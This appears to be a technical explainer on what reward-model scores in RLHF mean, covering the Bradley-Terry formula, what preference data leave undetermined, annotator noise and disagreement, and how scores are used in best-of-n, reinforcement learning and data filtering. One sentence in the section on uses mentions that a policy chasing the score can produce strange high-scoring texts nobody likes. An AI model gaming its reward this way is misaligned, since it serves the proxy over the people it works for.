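# What a reward model's score means: ranking, good/bad classification, and the use of scores in training and selection

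## Where does a reward model's number come from?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. The prompt is the text a user gives a language model, such as "What is the capital of France?", and the response is the text the language model produces, such as "Paris". Developers use reward models to train language models to give responses that people prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training can involve far more responses than people could read, so developers use the reward model's scores in place of human judgement.

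The training data of most reward models consist of choices between two responses. Developers fit a formula to those choices, and the formula produces the scores. Because the data contain no marks for individual responses, it is a mistake to read a score as a school mark, with high numbers for good work and negative numbers for bad work.

The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here, the actions are responses. The policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, so two responses sampled for the same prompt will usually differ.

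To collect data, developers sample two responses to the same prompt and ask an annotator which is better. The two responses and the label marking the preferred one form a preference pair. In *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the annotator prefers it to a vague response about light and the atmosphere. The labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). Annotators sometimes rank more than two responses at once. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, they ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

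The usual reason for asking people to compare responses rather than score them, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is that people often find comparisons easier and make them more reliably.

### From text to a single number

A reward model is normally a language model whose last step has been changed to produce a score. An ordinary language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each position internally as a long list of numbers, and gives a probability to each possible next token. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes how developers get a score instead. They join the prompt and response into one sequence, feed it through the model, and take the list of numbers at the final token, which marks the end of the text. A linear layer then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give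 the score. The standard method discards the model's outputs at all earlier positions.

This construction does not limit the sum to a range such as 0 to 10, and the sum can be negative. Before training, the new layer's weights are arbitrary, so the score is too.

Reward models vary a great deal in size and quality. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, builds its reward model by training a 72-billion-parameter language model for a single pass over human preference pairs (longer training gave no improvement). *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, freezes a language model of about one billion parameters and trains only a small network on top of it, using 8,000 pairs. The resulting reward model ranked 60 to 61 percent of its own training pairs correctly, where chance would give 50. Both models return a single number for a response, and a reader can't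 tell from that number alone how large or how good the model is.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To train on choices, developers need a rule that connects two scores to a choice. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model. Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that an annotator prefers response 1 is then

P(1 preferred to 2) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

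Dividing top and bottom by e^(r₁) gives a second form of the same thing:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with zero giving one half. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, called the gap from here on, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability.

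The formula treats annotators' preferences as probabilistic. Even if response 1 has the higher score, annotators will sometimes choose response 2, because people disagree or make mistakes. The formula assumes that how often they do so depends on the gap between the scores. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well. *From Approximation to Emergence* is more reserved, saying that the formula is useful because it gives a simple loss, but that it doesn't capture every source of variation in what people prefer.

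The loss is the quantity that training makes small. For one preference pair it is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where "log" is the natural logarithm. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the annotator actually made. Minimising its average over all pairs amounts to finding the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

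If the chosen response in a pair currently scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the gap is 1. Since σ(1) is 0.731, the reward model predicts a 73 percent probability that the annotator prefers the chosen response. The loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313. The model already favors the chosen response, and training on this pair will raise the predicted probability.

Training lowers the loss by following its slope. Raising the chosen score slightly lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − 0.731 = 0.269, and lowering the rejected score has the same effect. Training therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal force. If training could adjust the two scores directly, a step size of 0.1 would move them from 2 and 1 to about 2.027 and 0.973. The gap would grow from 1 to 1.054, and the predicted preference would rise from 73 to 74 percent.

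The strength of the push depends on how wrong the prediction was:

| Chosen score | Rejected score | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2 | 27% | 1.313 | 0.731 |

During training, a pair that the reward model ranks in the wrong order has a large effect on it, while a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin has very little.

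In a real reward model, training can change the two scores only by changing the network's weights, which also produce the scores of every other text. This lets the model score a response that no annotator has read, but it also means that training on one pair about the colour of the sky may slightly shift the scores of poems.

### Roast pork and chess

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952, long before language models existed. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traces his interest to sensory testing, where people compare the taste or smell of foods. He wanted a way to run experiments when "no natural measuring scale is available". The tasters compared two samples at a time because people judge flavours more easily when they have only a few to consider.

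In this older version, each item has a positive "worth", and the probability of choosing one item over another is its worth divided by the sum of the two worths. A reward model's score corresponds to the logarithm of the worth. Bradley works through a taste test of four variants of one product, with 372 comparisons. The fitted worths, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Tasters compared the first variant with the second 140 times and chose the first 28 times, compared with about 24 expected from the fitted worths. No taster compared the third variant with the fourth, but tasters compared each of them with the other two, so the model can still predict that people would choose the third over the fourth about 62 percent of the time. Bradley allows such gaps as long as the items don't fall into two groups with no comparison between them.

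Another of his examples shows the risk of pooling different people's judgments. Two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three different diets. One judge chose the first diet in one of ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven of ten. Pooling their choices made the three diets look fairly similar, and the pooled worths did not match either judge's taste. Preference data for reward models also usually come from many annotators.

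Bradley credits the Bradley-Terry formula to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who proposed it in 1929 for rating chess players. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, derived it from the axiom that the relative odds of picking one item over another do not depend on which other items are on offer. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews these and other derivations and adds a new one, in which Bradley-Terry is the simplest model, by an explicit measure of simplicity, that meets certain plausible constraints. These derivations give several decent reasons to start with the formula, but none of them shows that annotators comparing chatbot responses behave as it requires.

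Bradley estimated a separate score for each of four products. With language models, a reward model instead computes the score from the text.

### What developers do with the score

Once they have trained a reward model, developers mostly use it in three ways.

The simplest method is best-of-n. The policy produces n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which do extra computation on each query, often use related techniques.

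Reinforcement learning does change the policy. The policy responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that responses with high scores become more probable. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, a policy that chases the score without restraint can end up with strange texts that score well and that nobody likes. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a fixed reference policy, which is typically the language model as it was before this stage. The policy then maximises

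average score − β × KL(policy, reference)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. For a response twice as probable under the policy as under the reference, the logarithm is log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, the penalty for that response is 0.07 points of score. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began.

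The remaining use is filtering data. Developers generate many responses to many prompts, keep those with high scores, and train the language model to imitate them. Lambert illustrates two ways of choosing, using five prompts with four responses each. The first keeps the best response to each prompt, with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The second pools all twenty responses and keeps the five with the highest scores, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The second method selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth.

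### Places, degrees and kilograms

Whether any of these uses makes sense depends on what kind of number a score is. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens, in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), sorted scales by the information that their numbers carry, and three of his types matter here. (His fourth, the nominal scale, covers numbers that serve only as names, like those on football shirts.)

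On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters. For example, finishing places in a race show that the first runner beat the second, but not whether the gap was a hundredth of a second or a minute. Replacing 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 5 and 40 would preserve the same information.

On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as 10, because in Fahrenheit the ratio is 68 to 50, or 1.36. The zero is also a convention, since 0 degrees Celsius marks the freezing point of water and not an absence of heat.

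A ratio scale has a true zero, so zero kilograms means no mass. A 10-kilogram sack is twice as heavy as a 5-kilogram sack whether they are weighed in kilograms or pounds. The unit is the only thing left to choose, and once someone selects it, the measurement is unique (Narens and Luce, 1986).

### Four scores

Suppose a developer has a reward model trained on preference pairs and tries it on two prompts. Prompt A asks for the sum of a few numbers, and the reward model scores the policy's two responses 7 and 5. Prompt B asks for a short poem, and the policy's two poems score 1 and −1.

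The developer wants to use these four scores to answer several questions. Are both answers to the sum good, and is the poem that scored −1 bad? The gap is 2 points on each prompt, so is one poem better than the other by as much as one answer to the sum is better than the other? Is the policy better at arithmetic than at writing verse? If the next training set has room for only two of the four responses, should the developer keep the answers to the sum, which scored 7 and 5, and discard both poems?

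## What do comparisons determine about the score, and what do they leave free?

A short calculation answers some of the developer's questions about the four scores. Take a trained reward model r and make a second one, r′, by adding a constant C(x) to the score of every response to prompt x. This constant is the prompt offset, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. For any two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt,

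r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)]
= r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

r and r′ have the same Bradley-Terry loss, the same pairwise accuracy (the share of pairs in the right order) and the same ranking of the responses to a prompt, because all three depend only on these differences. Best-of-n also keeps the same response under both models, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise*.

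Adding 10 to every score for prompt B changes the two poems' scores from 1 and −1 to 11 and 9. The gap is still 2, so the predicted preference for the first poem is still 88 percent, and the loss is still 0.127 if the annotator preferred it. But the second poem's score is no longer negative, and both poems now outscore both answers to the sum, which stay at 7 and 5. The two versions of the reward model fit the preference pairs in the training data equally well, and collecting more pairs of the same kind would not change that. The developer therefore can't conclude from the −1 that the second poem is bad, or from the 7 and the 5 that the answers are good.

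### Why noisy labels carry more information

If annotators never made mistakes and never disagreed, their labels would fix only the order of the responses to each prompt, and any order-preserving transformation of the scores would fit the labels equally well. On prompt A, they would always choose the response that scored 7 over the one that scored 5. Scores of 7 and 6.99 would fit those labels just as well, and so would 700 and 5. A thousand more labels for this pair would add nothing because they would all be the same.

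Real annotators do disagree, and their rate of disagreement reveals the gap. If 88 of 100 annotators prefer the first response, running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards gives

gap = log(p / (1 − p)) = log(0.88 / 0.12) = 1.99

If only 60 prefer it, the gap is 0.41. Noisy comparisons therefore reveal more about a reward than perfect ones, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

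Comparisons determine the size of the gap between two scores only if the noise model is known. If two responses have true quality u₁ and u₂, and the annotators' noise has spread s in the same unit, the probability of preferring response 1 is σ((u₁ − u₂)/s). The labels determine this ratio, but not the difference in quality or the noise separately, since halving both would leave the probability unchanged. Reward models set s to 1, so a gap between scores measures the difference in quality in units of noise. The level of the scores is still free, because adding the same constant to u₁ and u₂ doesn't change the probability either.

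The shape of the noise is also an assumption. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out one way to arrive at the formula. Each response has a fixed true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator chooses the response with the larger total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. If it follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), the result is a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. The same choices then give different gaps:

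| Share of annotators preferring response 1 | Gap with logistic noise | Gap with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |

Both models give the higher score to the response that most annotators prefer, so they rank responses in the same order. But the gaps between scores differ in a way that rescaling can't remove. The gap when 99 percent of annotators prefer one response is about 11 times the gap when 60 percent do with logistic noise, and about 9 times with Gaussian noise.

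In principle, the data could show which model is right. Suppose 75 percent of annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, and 75 percent prefer response 2 to response 3. The logistic model predicts that 90.0 percent will prefer response 1 to response 3, and the Gaussian model predicts 91.1 percent. Telling these predictions apart would take nearly 3,000 labels on that one pair. Sun and colleagues say the logistic model became more common because it fits somewhat better in practice and is mathematically convenient.

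The noise may also differ between prompts. Annotators will mostly agree when checking a sum, but less so when comparing poems, because their tastes differ. If the spread of the noise is four times as large for poems, a difference in quality that gives a gap of 2 on prompt A gives a gap of only 0.5 on prompt B. The gaps on the developer's two prompts are both 2, so the reward model predicts the same rate of agreement on each, but the differences in quality may not be equal.

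The noise need not come from annotators. Some developers make preference pairs by taking the chosen response from a good text generator and the rejected one from a bad generator. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly for such pairs if the two generators work independently. A suitable score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the good generator and its probability under the bad one. If one response is four times as probable under the good generator as under the bad one, and another is half as probable, their scores differ by log 8, or about 2.08. This gap measures a difference between the two generators rather than anyone's opinion of the responses.

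### When the formula is wrong

Preferences may not fit any set of scores. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, but training will still assign a score to each response.

Pukdee and colleagues show that training finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. If responses 1 and 2 are compared far more often than the other pairs, the best fit ranks response 1 first, response 3 second and response 2 last. If most comparisons are between responses 2 and 3, response 2 ranks first. In a case like this, the ranking depends on which pairs the developer chose to collect,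 even though the annotators' preferences stay the same.

### Exactly what stays free

Skalse and colleagues study which reward functions still fit the data when there is unlimited data. If more than one fits, the reward is only partially identifiable. Their setting is broader than scoring a finished response, because an agent moves through states and earns a reward at each step. A complete run is called a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. For a language model, one can think of the prompt as the starting state and the response as the trajectory.

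For each kind of data, they ask which changes to the reward would leave the data exactly as they were:

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | k-initial potential shaping |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of trajectories | None |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least k-initial potential shaping and positive linear scaling |
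| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive linear scaling, and at most zero-preserving monotonic transformations |
| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | k-initial potential shaping and positive linear scaling |

In every row, the rewards of steps that can't occur are also free. The noise in this table is logistic with a known strength.

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink per step. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, leaving −Φ(starting state). "k-initial" means that Φ has the same value, k, at every possible starting state, so every return falls by k. In other words, noisy comparisons of whole trajectories determine the returns up to one additive constant. The proof compares every trajectory with a single reference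 trajectory. The preference rates determine each return relative to the reference, but not the reference's own return.

One constant is enough here because Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between trajectories with different starting states. In most preference data for language models, both responses share a prompt, so Φ can take a different value at each prompt without changing any comparison. This again leaves the prompt offset C(x) free.

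Comparisons of fragments leave no such freedom because one of the fragments is empty and so has a return of exactly zero. The rate at which people prefer a single step to no step therefore gives the reward for that step. Preference pairs for language models have no equivalent of the empty fragment, since annotators compare two responses and neither is defined to have a score of zero.

Positive linear scaling multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. A zero-preserving monotonic transformation keeps the order of single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero, but can otherwise change their sizes. Which of these transformations noiseless labels allow depends on the environment. In one example from the paper, one action earns 1 and another earns 1 + γ, which is exactly what the first action earns over two steps. The labels include this tie, and only linear scaling preserves it. A reward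 model that gives one score to a whole response doesn't add rewards across steps, so noiseless labels allow every order-preserving transformation.

The last row of the table shows that choices between gambles, like noise, can provide information about gaps. Someone who prefers response 2 for certain to an even chance of response 1 or response 3 values response 2 above the midpoint between responses 1 and 3. Ordinary preference pairs don't include gambles.

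Skalse and colleagues caution that finite data don't reveal the exact rate at which people prefer one response to another. They add that the results for noisy labels depend heavily on the logistic form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the gaps.

### A map with thousands of islands

The data can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each response and a line between any two responses that annotators compared. Score gaps add up along a chain of lines. If response 1 is 1 point above response 2, and response 2 is half a point above response 3, then response 1 is 1.5 points above response 3, even if nobody compared them. This is how Bradley's taste test could compare two product variants that no taster had tried together. If no chain connects two responses, the data don't determine the gap between them, so the scores in each connected part of the graph can move up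 or down together by a separate constant.

Each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so the scores have at least one free constant per prompt. A prompt can have more than one. If it has four responses and annotators compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth, the graph for that prompt has two parts, each with its own constant. The data then don't determine whether the better response in one pair beats the worse response in the other. InstructGPT's annotators avoided this by ranking all of a prompt's responses together.

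Most datasets are much sparser than that. According to Sun and colleagues, a typical dataset compares each response only once, which gives half as many comparisons as responses. A dataset of 8,000 such pairs forms a graph of 16,000 responses in 8,000 separate parts. They contrast this with chatbot arenas, which rank language models by people's choices between their answers. One arena collected over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. All the models are in one connected graph, so only one constant is free, and there are more than enough comparisons to estimate a separate score for each model. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons requires the number of comparisons to grow at least as fast as N log N, and reward model datasets fall far short of this.

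Reward models work anyway because the network tends to give similar texts similar scores, so it doesn't have to estimate each score separately. Sun and colleagues compare this to predicting a new sports team's strength from its line-up and funding before its first match.

A simple reward model with two features shows what this can and can't supply. Suppose the score is

score = a × (1 if the response is correct) + b × (1 if the prompt asks for a poem)

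The weight a can be learned from a few prompts and applied to all the others, including ones that no annotator has seen. Two responses to the same prompt have the same value for the second feature, so the weight b cancels out of every gap and training leaves it at its initial value. In this model, b is the difference between the offset of poem prompts and the offset of all other prompts.

When a real network learns the score gaps between answers to the same prompt, this also affects the prompt's overall score level. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, for example, the network may learn to score longer texts higher. Prompts that call for long answers will then get high scores overall. The network gives each prompt a definite level, but that level was never checked against any label. The recovery guarantee that Pukdee and colleagues prove is limited in the same way, since it covers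 only pairs that were compared in the data.

### A theorem about convergence

Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons, a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula for some true reward.
- The true reward depends on the text only through a known embedding, a list of d numbers computed from the prompt and the response, and it changes smoothly as those numbers change.
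- Few pairs have a preference probability close to 0 or 1.
- The network is of a standard type, with no weight larger than 1, a limit on how many weights are not zero, and a size that grows with the number of pairs.
- Training comes close to the lowest loss that such a network can reach.

The theorem allows the two responses in a pair to answer different prompts. If the data include enough comparisons across prompts, only one constant is left undetermined for the whole reward model. But the theorem bounds the average error over pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs. If the two responses in each training pair always share a prompt, the guarantee covers only score gaps between responses to the same prompt, and each prompt keeps its own undetermined constant.

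Convergence can also be extremely slow. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−(1 + α)b / ((1 + α)b + d))

where n is the number of pairs, b now stands for the smoothness of the reward, and α, between 0 and 1, is larger when extreme preferences are rarer. Take b = 2 and α = 1. If the embedding has four numbers, the exponent is −1/2, and a hundred times as much data makes the bound ten times smaller. If it has 2,000 numbers, which is more like the embeddings of real language models, a hundred times as much data makes the bound less than 1 percent smaller. Reward models evidently learn faster than this, perhaps because the reward really depends on far fewer than 2,000 numbers, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

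Large gaps between two responses' scores are the hardest to recover from comparisons. A reward model that predicts a preference of 51 percent when the truth is 50 gets the gap wrong by 0.04, while one that predicts 99 percent when the truth is 98 gets it wrong by 0.70. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare responses that are fairly close in quality.

### When every label agrees

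At 100 percent agreement, no finite gap fits best, because the loss for a pair, −log σ(gap), keeps falling as the gap grows. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point this out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and add that a few labels can easily be unanimous even when opinion is divided. If 80 percent of people prefer a response, the correct gap is log 4, or 1.39. But there is a 51 percent chance that three randomly chosen annotators will all prefer it, and then the best-fitting gap is infinite.

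When each pair has only one label, every pair is unanimous. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) makes this point about the common case in which a dataset records only two responses to each prompt. Fitting any one of these pairs on its own would push the score gap between its two responses to infinity.

In practice, something always keeps the gaps finite. One possibility is that training simply stops. Take a single pair whose scores start out equal, and adjust the two scores directly with a step size of 0.1, as in the worked example of the Bradley-Terry loss. The gap then grows as follows:

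| Training steps | Gap | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 100 | 2.9 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 99.95% |

Growth slows down but never stops, and in the later rows ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 points.

Developers can also add a penalty for large scores or gaps to the loss, which is a form of regularisation. If the penalty is 0.1 times half the square of the gap, the loss for a unanimous pair is lowest at a gap of 1.6. If the multiplier is 0.01, it is lowest at 3.4. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models in practice underfit unanimous pairs, and that regularisation is an important part of training them. The annotators' choices don't determine the strength of the penalty, so they don't determine the gap.

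A network's limited ability to tell pairs apart can also keep the gaps from growing, and the resulting gaps are more informative. Suppose annotators preferred the clearer response in 80 of 100 pairs that are so similar the network can't tell them apart. The network has to give all 100 pairs the same gap, and the best one is 1.39, the correct value for an 80 percent preference. A network large enough to memorise each pair can instead keep widening each gap in favour of the response labelled as preferred in that pair.

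You can't tell from the final scores which of these processes set the size of a gap. A gap of 2.9 may mean that 95 percent of a large group of annotators preferred one response, or that a single annotator preferred it once and training ran for a hundred steps.

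## What does a gap of one or two points mean?

If training has gone well, the gap between two responses' scores matches the rates at which annotators would choose each one. The gap is then the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scored response. Each extra point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

| Gap | Odds | Probability of preferring the higher-scored response | Choices that go the other way |
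|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 1 in 3.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 1 in 8.4 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 1 in 21 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 1 in 149 |
| 10 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% | 1 in 22,027 |

A response that scores 4 is not twice as good as one that scores 2. Adding 10 to every score for the prompt changes these scores to 14 and 12 and their ratio from 2 to 1.17, but leaves every prediction the same. A gap of zero always means a predicted even split between annotators, so a gap of 4 is twice a gap of 2, but only in log-odds. The odds that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response rise from 7.4 to 55, and the probability rises from 88 to 98 percent.

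*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single score as the probability that a response is correct. It says that applications that need this probability have to add a calibration layer to convert the scores.

### Spelling slips and medical errors

A gap measures how reliably annotators choose one response over another, not how much better that response is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two pairs of responses. The first pair is identical except for an obvious spelling error in one response. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone will choose the better response in both pairs. If 99 percent do, both gaps are 4.6, and a policy trained on these scores would gain as much from fixing the spelling as from fixing the medical advice.

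The Bradley-Terry formula would give the two cases different gaps only if annotators made far more mistakes about spelling. If the medical correction is worth 100 times as much as the spelling correction, and the noise has the same spread in both cases, then a medical gap of 4.6 implies a spelling gap of 0.046. Only 51 percent of annotators should then choose the correctly spelled response. In practice, annotators choose it almost every time because the misspelling is easy to see. The size of a gap therefore depends on how easily people can spot a difference as well as on how much it matters.

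### Three reasons for 75 percent

A reward model can also learn the same gap from different kinds of disagreement among annotators. Suppose 75 percent of the labels for a pair favour response 1, so the model learns a gap of 1.10. This could happen in several ways. Every annotator may find response 1 slightly better and choose it three times out of four. Response 1 may be much better, but in a way that is hard to check, so annotators often get it wrong. Or three quarters of the annotators may always prefer response 1, while the rest want something else from an answer and always prefer response 2.

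Developers can detect lasting disagreement by asking the same people the same question again. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) compares how often two different annotators disagree with how often one annotator's two answers differ. In the 75 percent example, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 37.5 percent of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). One person's two answers also differ 37.5 percent of the time if each annotator wavers, but never differ if everyone has a fixed opinion. The paper counts a vote for response 1 as +1 and a vote for response 2 as −1, and proves that the difference between the two disagreement rates is half the variance of the annotators' personal averages.

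Asking annotators repeatedly about the same responses can identify those who have no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes checking whether annotators' answers change over time, with the wording of the question, or with the order of the responses. Developers could then give inconsistent annotators less weight during training. This wouldn't resolve disagreements between people with firm opinions. Repeated questions also can't separate a small difference in quality from one that is hard to judge, because people waver in both cases.

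### What pooling does to a minority

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. In its example, users of a chatbot that helps students apply to college compare answers with and without information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

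Suppose 80 percent of users are well off, find the extra information a nuisance, and lose 1 unit each from reading it, while the other 20 percent gain 10 units each. Users then gain 1.2 units on average from the information. But if all users vote for the answer that suits them, 80 percent vote against including it, and the answer that includes it scores 1.39 points lower.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data in which every pair is equally common, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats another. This ranking agrees with average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, and a mild technical condition holds. In the Pell Grant example, the distributions differ because the grant information divides people much more than other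 content does. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons.

That proof covers annotators who always choose the response they prefer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends it to noisy annotators, including those who follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Noisy choices reveal the size of reward gaps when everyone shares one underlying reward, but they don't reveal the average reward when people's rewards differ.

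Choices pooled from several annotators may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, even if each annotator's choices fit it exactly. Suppose half the annotators score three responses 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent between them. Then 69 percent of the pooled choices favor response 1 over response 2, and 69 percent favor response 2 over response 3, so the formula gives a gap of 0.80 for each pair. The two gaps add up to 1.60, which predicts that 83 percent will favor response 1 over response 3, but only 74 percent do.

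As a result, the ranking can depend on which responses the developer includes in the comparisons, even when the preferences contain no cycle. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in 19 Pew Research Center surveys, then calculated how Borda count would rank the possible answers. They could change the ranking for 306 questions by changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons, and in 136 cases the top answer changed.

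The Pell Grant result might seem to depend on users who never waver, but strong opinions also lose their force when annotators are noisy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider a population in which 70 percent prefer one response by 1 point and 30 percent prefer the other by M points:

| Strength of the minority's preference (M) | Average gap in the population | Share choosing the majority's response | Fitted gap |
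|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | +0.10 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | +0.05 |
| 1,000 | −299.3 | 51.2% | +0.05 |

Once members of the minority choose the response they prefer nearly every time, caring more about it can't change their votes, so the fitted gap stays positive however much they stand to lose.

### What choice rates can still recover

Aouad and colleagues show that the majority's choice has the higher average value if people's departures from the average are symmetric. In the table's population, they are far from symmetric. The sign estimator, the method Aouad and colleagues propose, uses a loss that depends only on whether the scores put each pair in the labelled order, so it recovers an order but not the size of the gaps. In a test on simulated people modelled on real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent.

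Recovering the average gap requires knowing something about who made each choice. Shirali and colleagues consider data in which every type of person labels every pair. If two types have gaps of g₁ and g₂, the odds that both choose response 1 rather than both choosing response 2 are

e^(g₁) × e^(g₂) = e^(g₁ + g₂)

The unanimous pairs therefore give the sum of the gaps, and half of this sum is the average gap. The researchers tested this by relabelling chatbot conversations to simulate users who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. A reward model trained on unanimous labels ranked 93.9 percent of test pairs in the same order as the average reward, compared with 89.6 percent for a model trained in the ordinary way.

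Even this average measures each person's gap in units of that person's own noise. If two people care equally about an answer but one judges more carefully, the careful person has the larger gap and so more influence on the average.

### Asking annotators to name a price

Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers should ask people how much better one response is than another. Their argument starts with a proof that no training method can always select the language model a developer most prefers if the method receives only comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

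In the proof, two models differ on just two prompts, for example a medical question and a request for a slogan. Model 1 gives the better medical answer and model 2 the better slogan. Two developers agree on both judgements, but one cares more about medicine and prefers model 1, while the other cares more about slogans and prefers model 2. Their comparison labels are identical, so any training method selects the same model for both, and one developer gets the model they like less.

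The theorem assumes noiseless labels, so it doesn't show that choice rates are useless. If the labels had Bradley-Terry noise with the same spread on every prompt, the developer who cares more about medicine would choose the better medical answer more reliably, and with enough labels we could tell the two developers apart. The spelling example is a stronger objection to using choice rates this way, because it suggests that the spread of the noise differs between prompts.

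Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets contain only one label per pair, which can't show how often people prefer one response to the other. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs, but pooling doesn't help much when the gap is very large. At a gap of 10, a developer would need about 22,000 labels to expect one dissenting choice.

Five labellers recorded the strength of their preferences directly by naming the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. The resulting dataset contains over 25,000 judgements of responses from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The labellers reported that naming a price took 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing a response. One pair with a high price, 6.34 after rescaling, consisted of a full answer about data structures and a response that was only a spreadsheet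 error message. A pair with a low price, 0.13, consisted of two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family".

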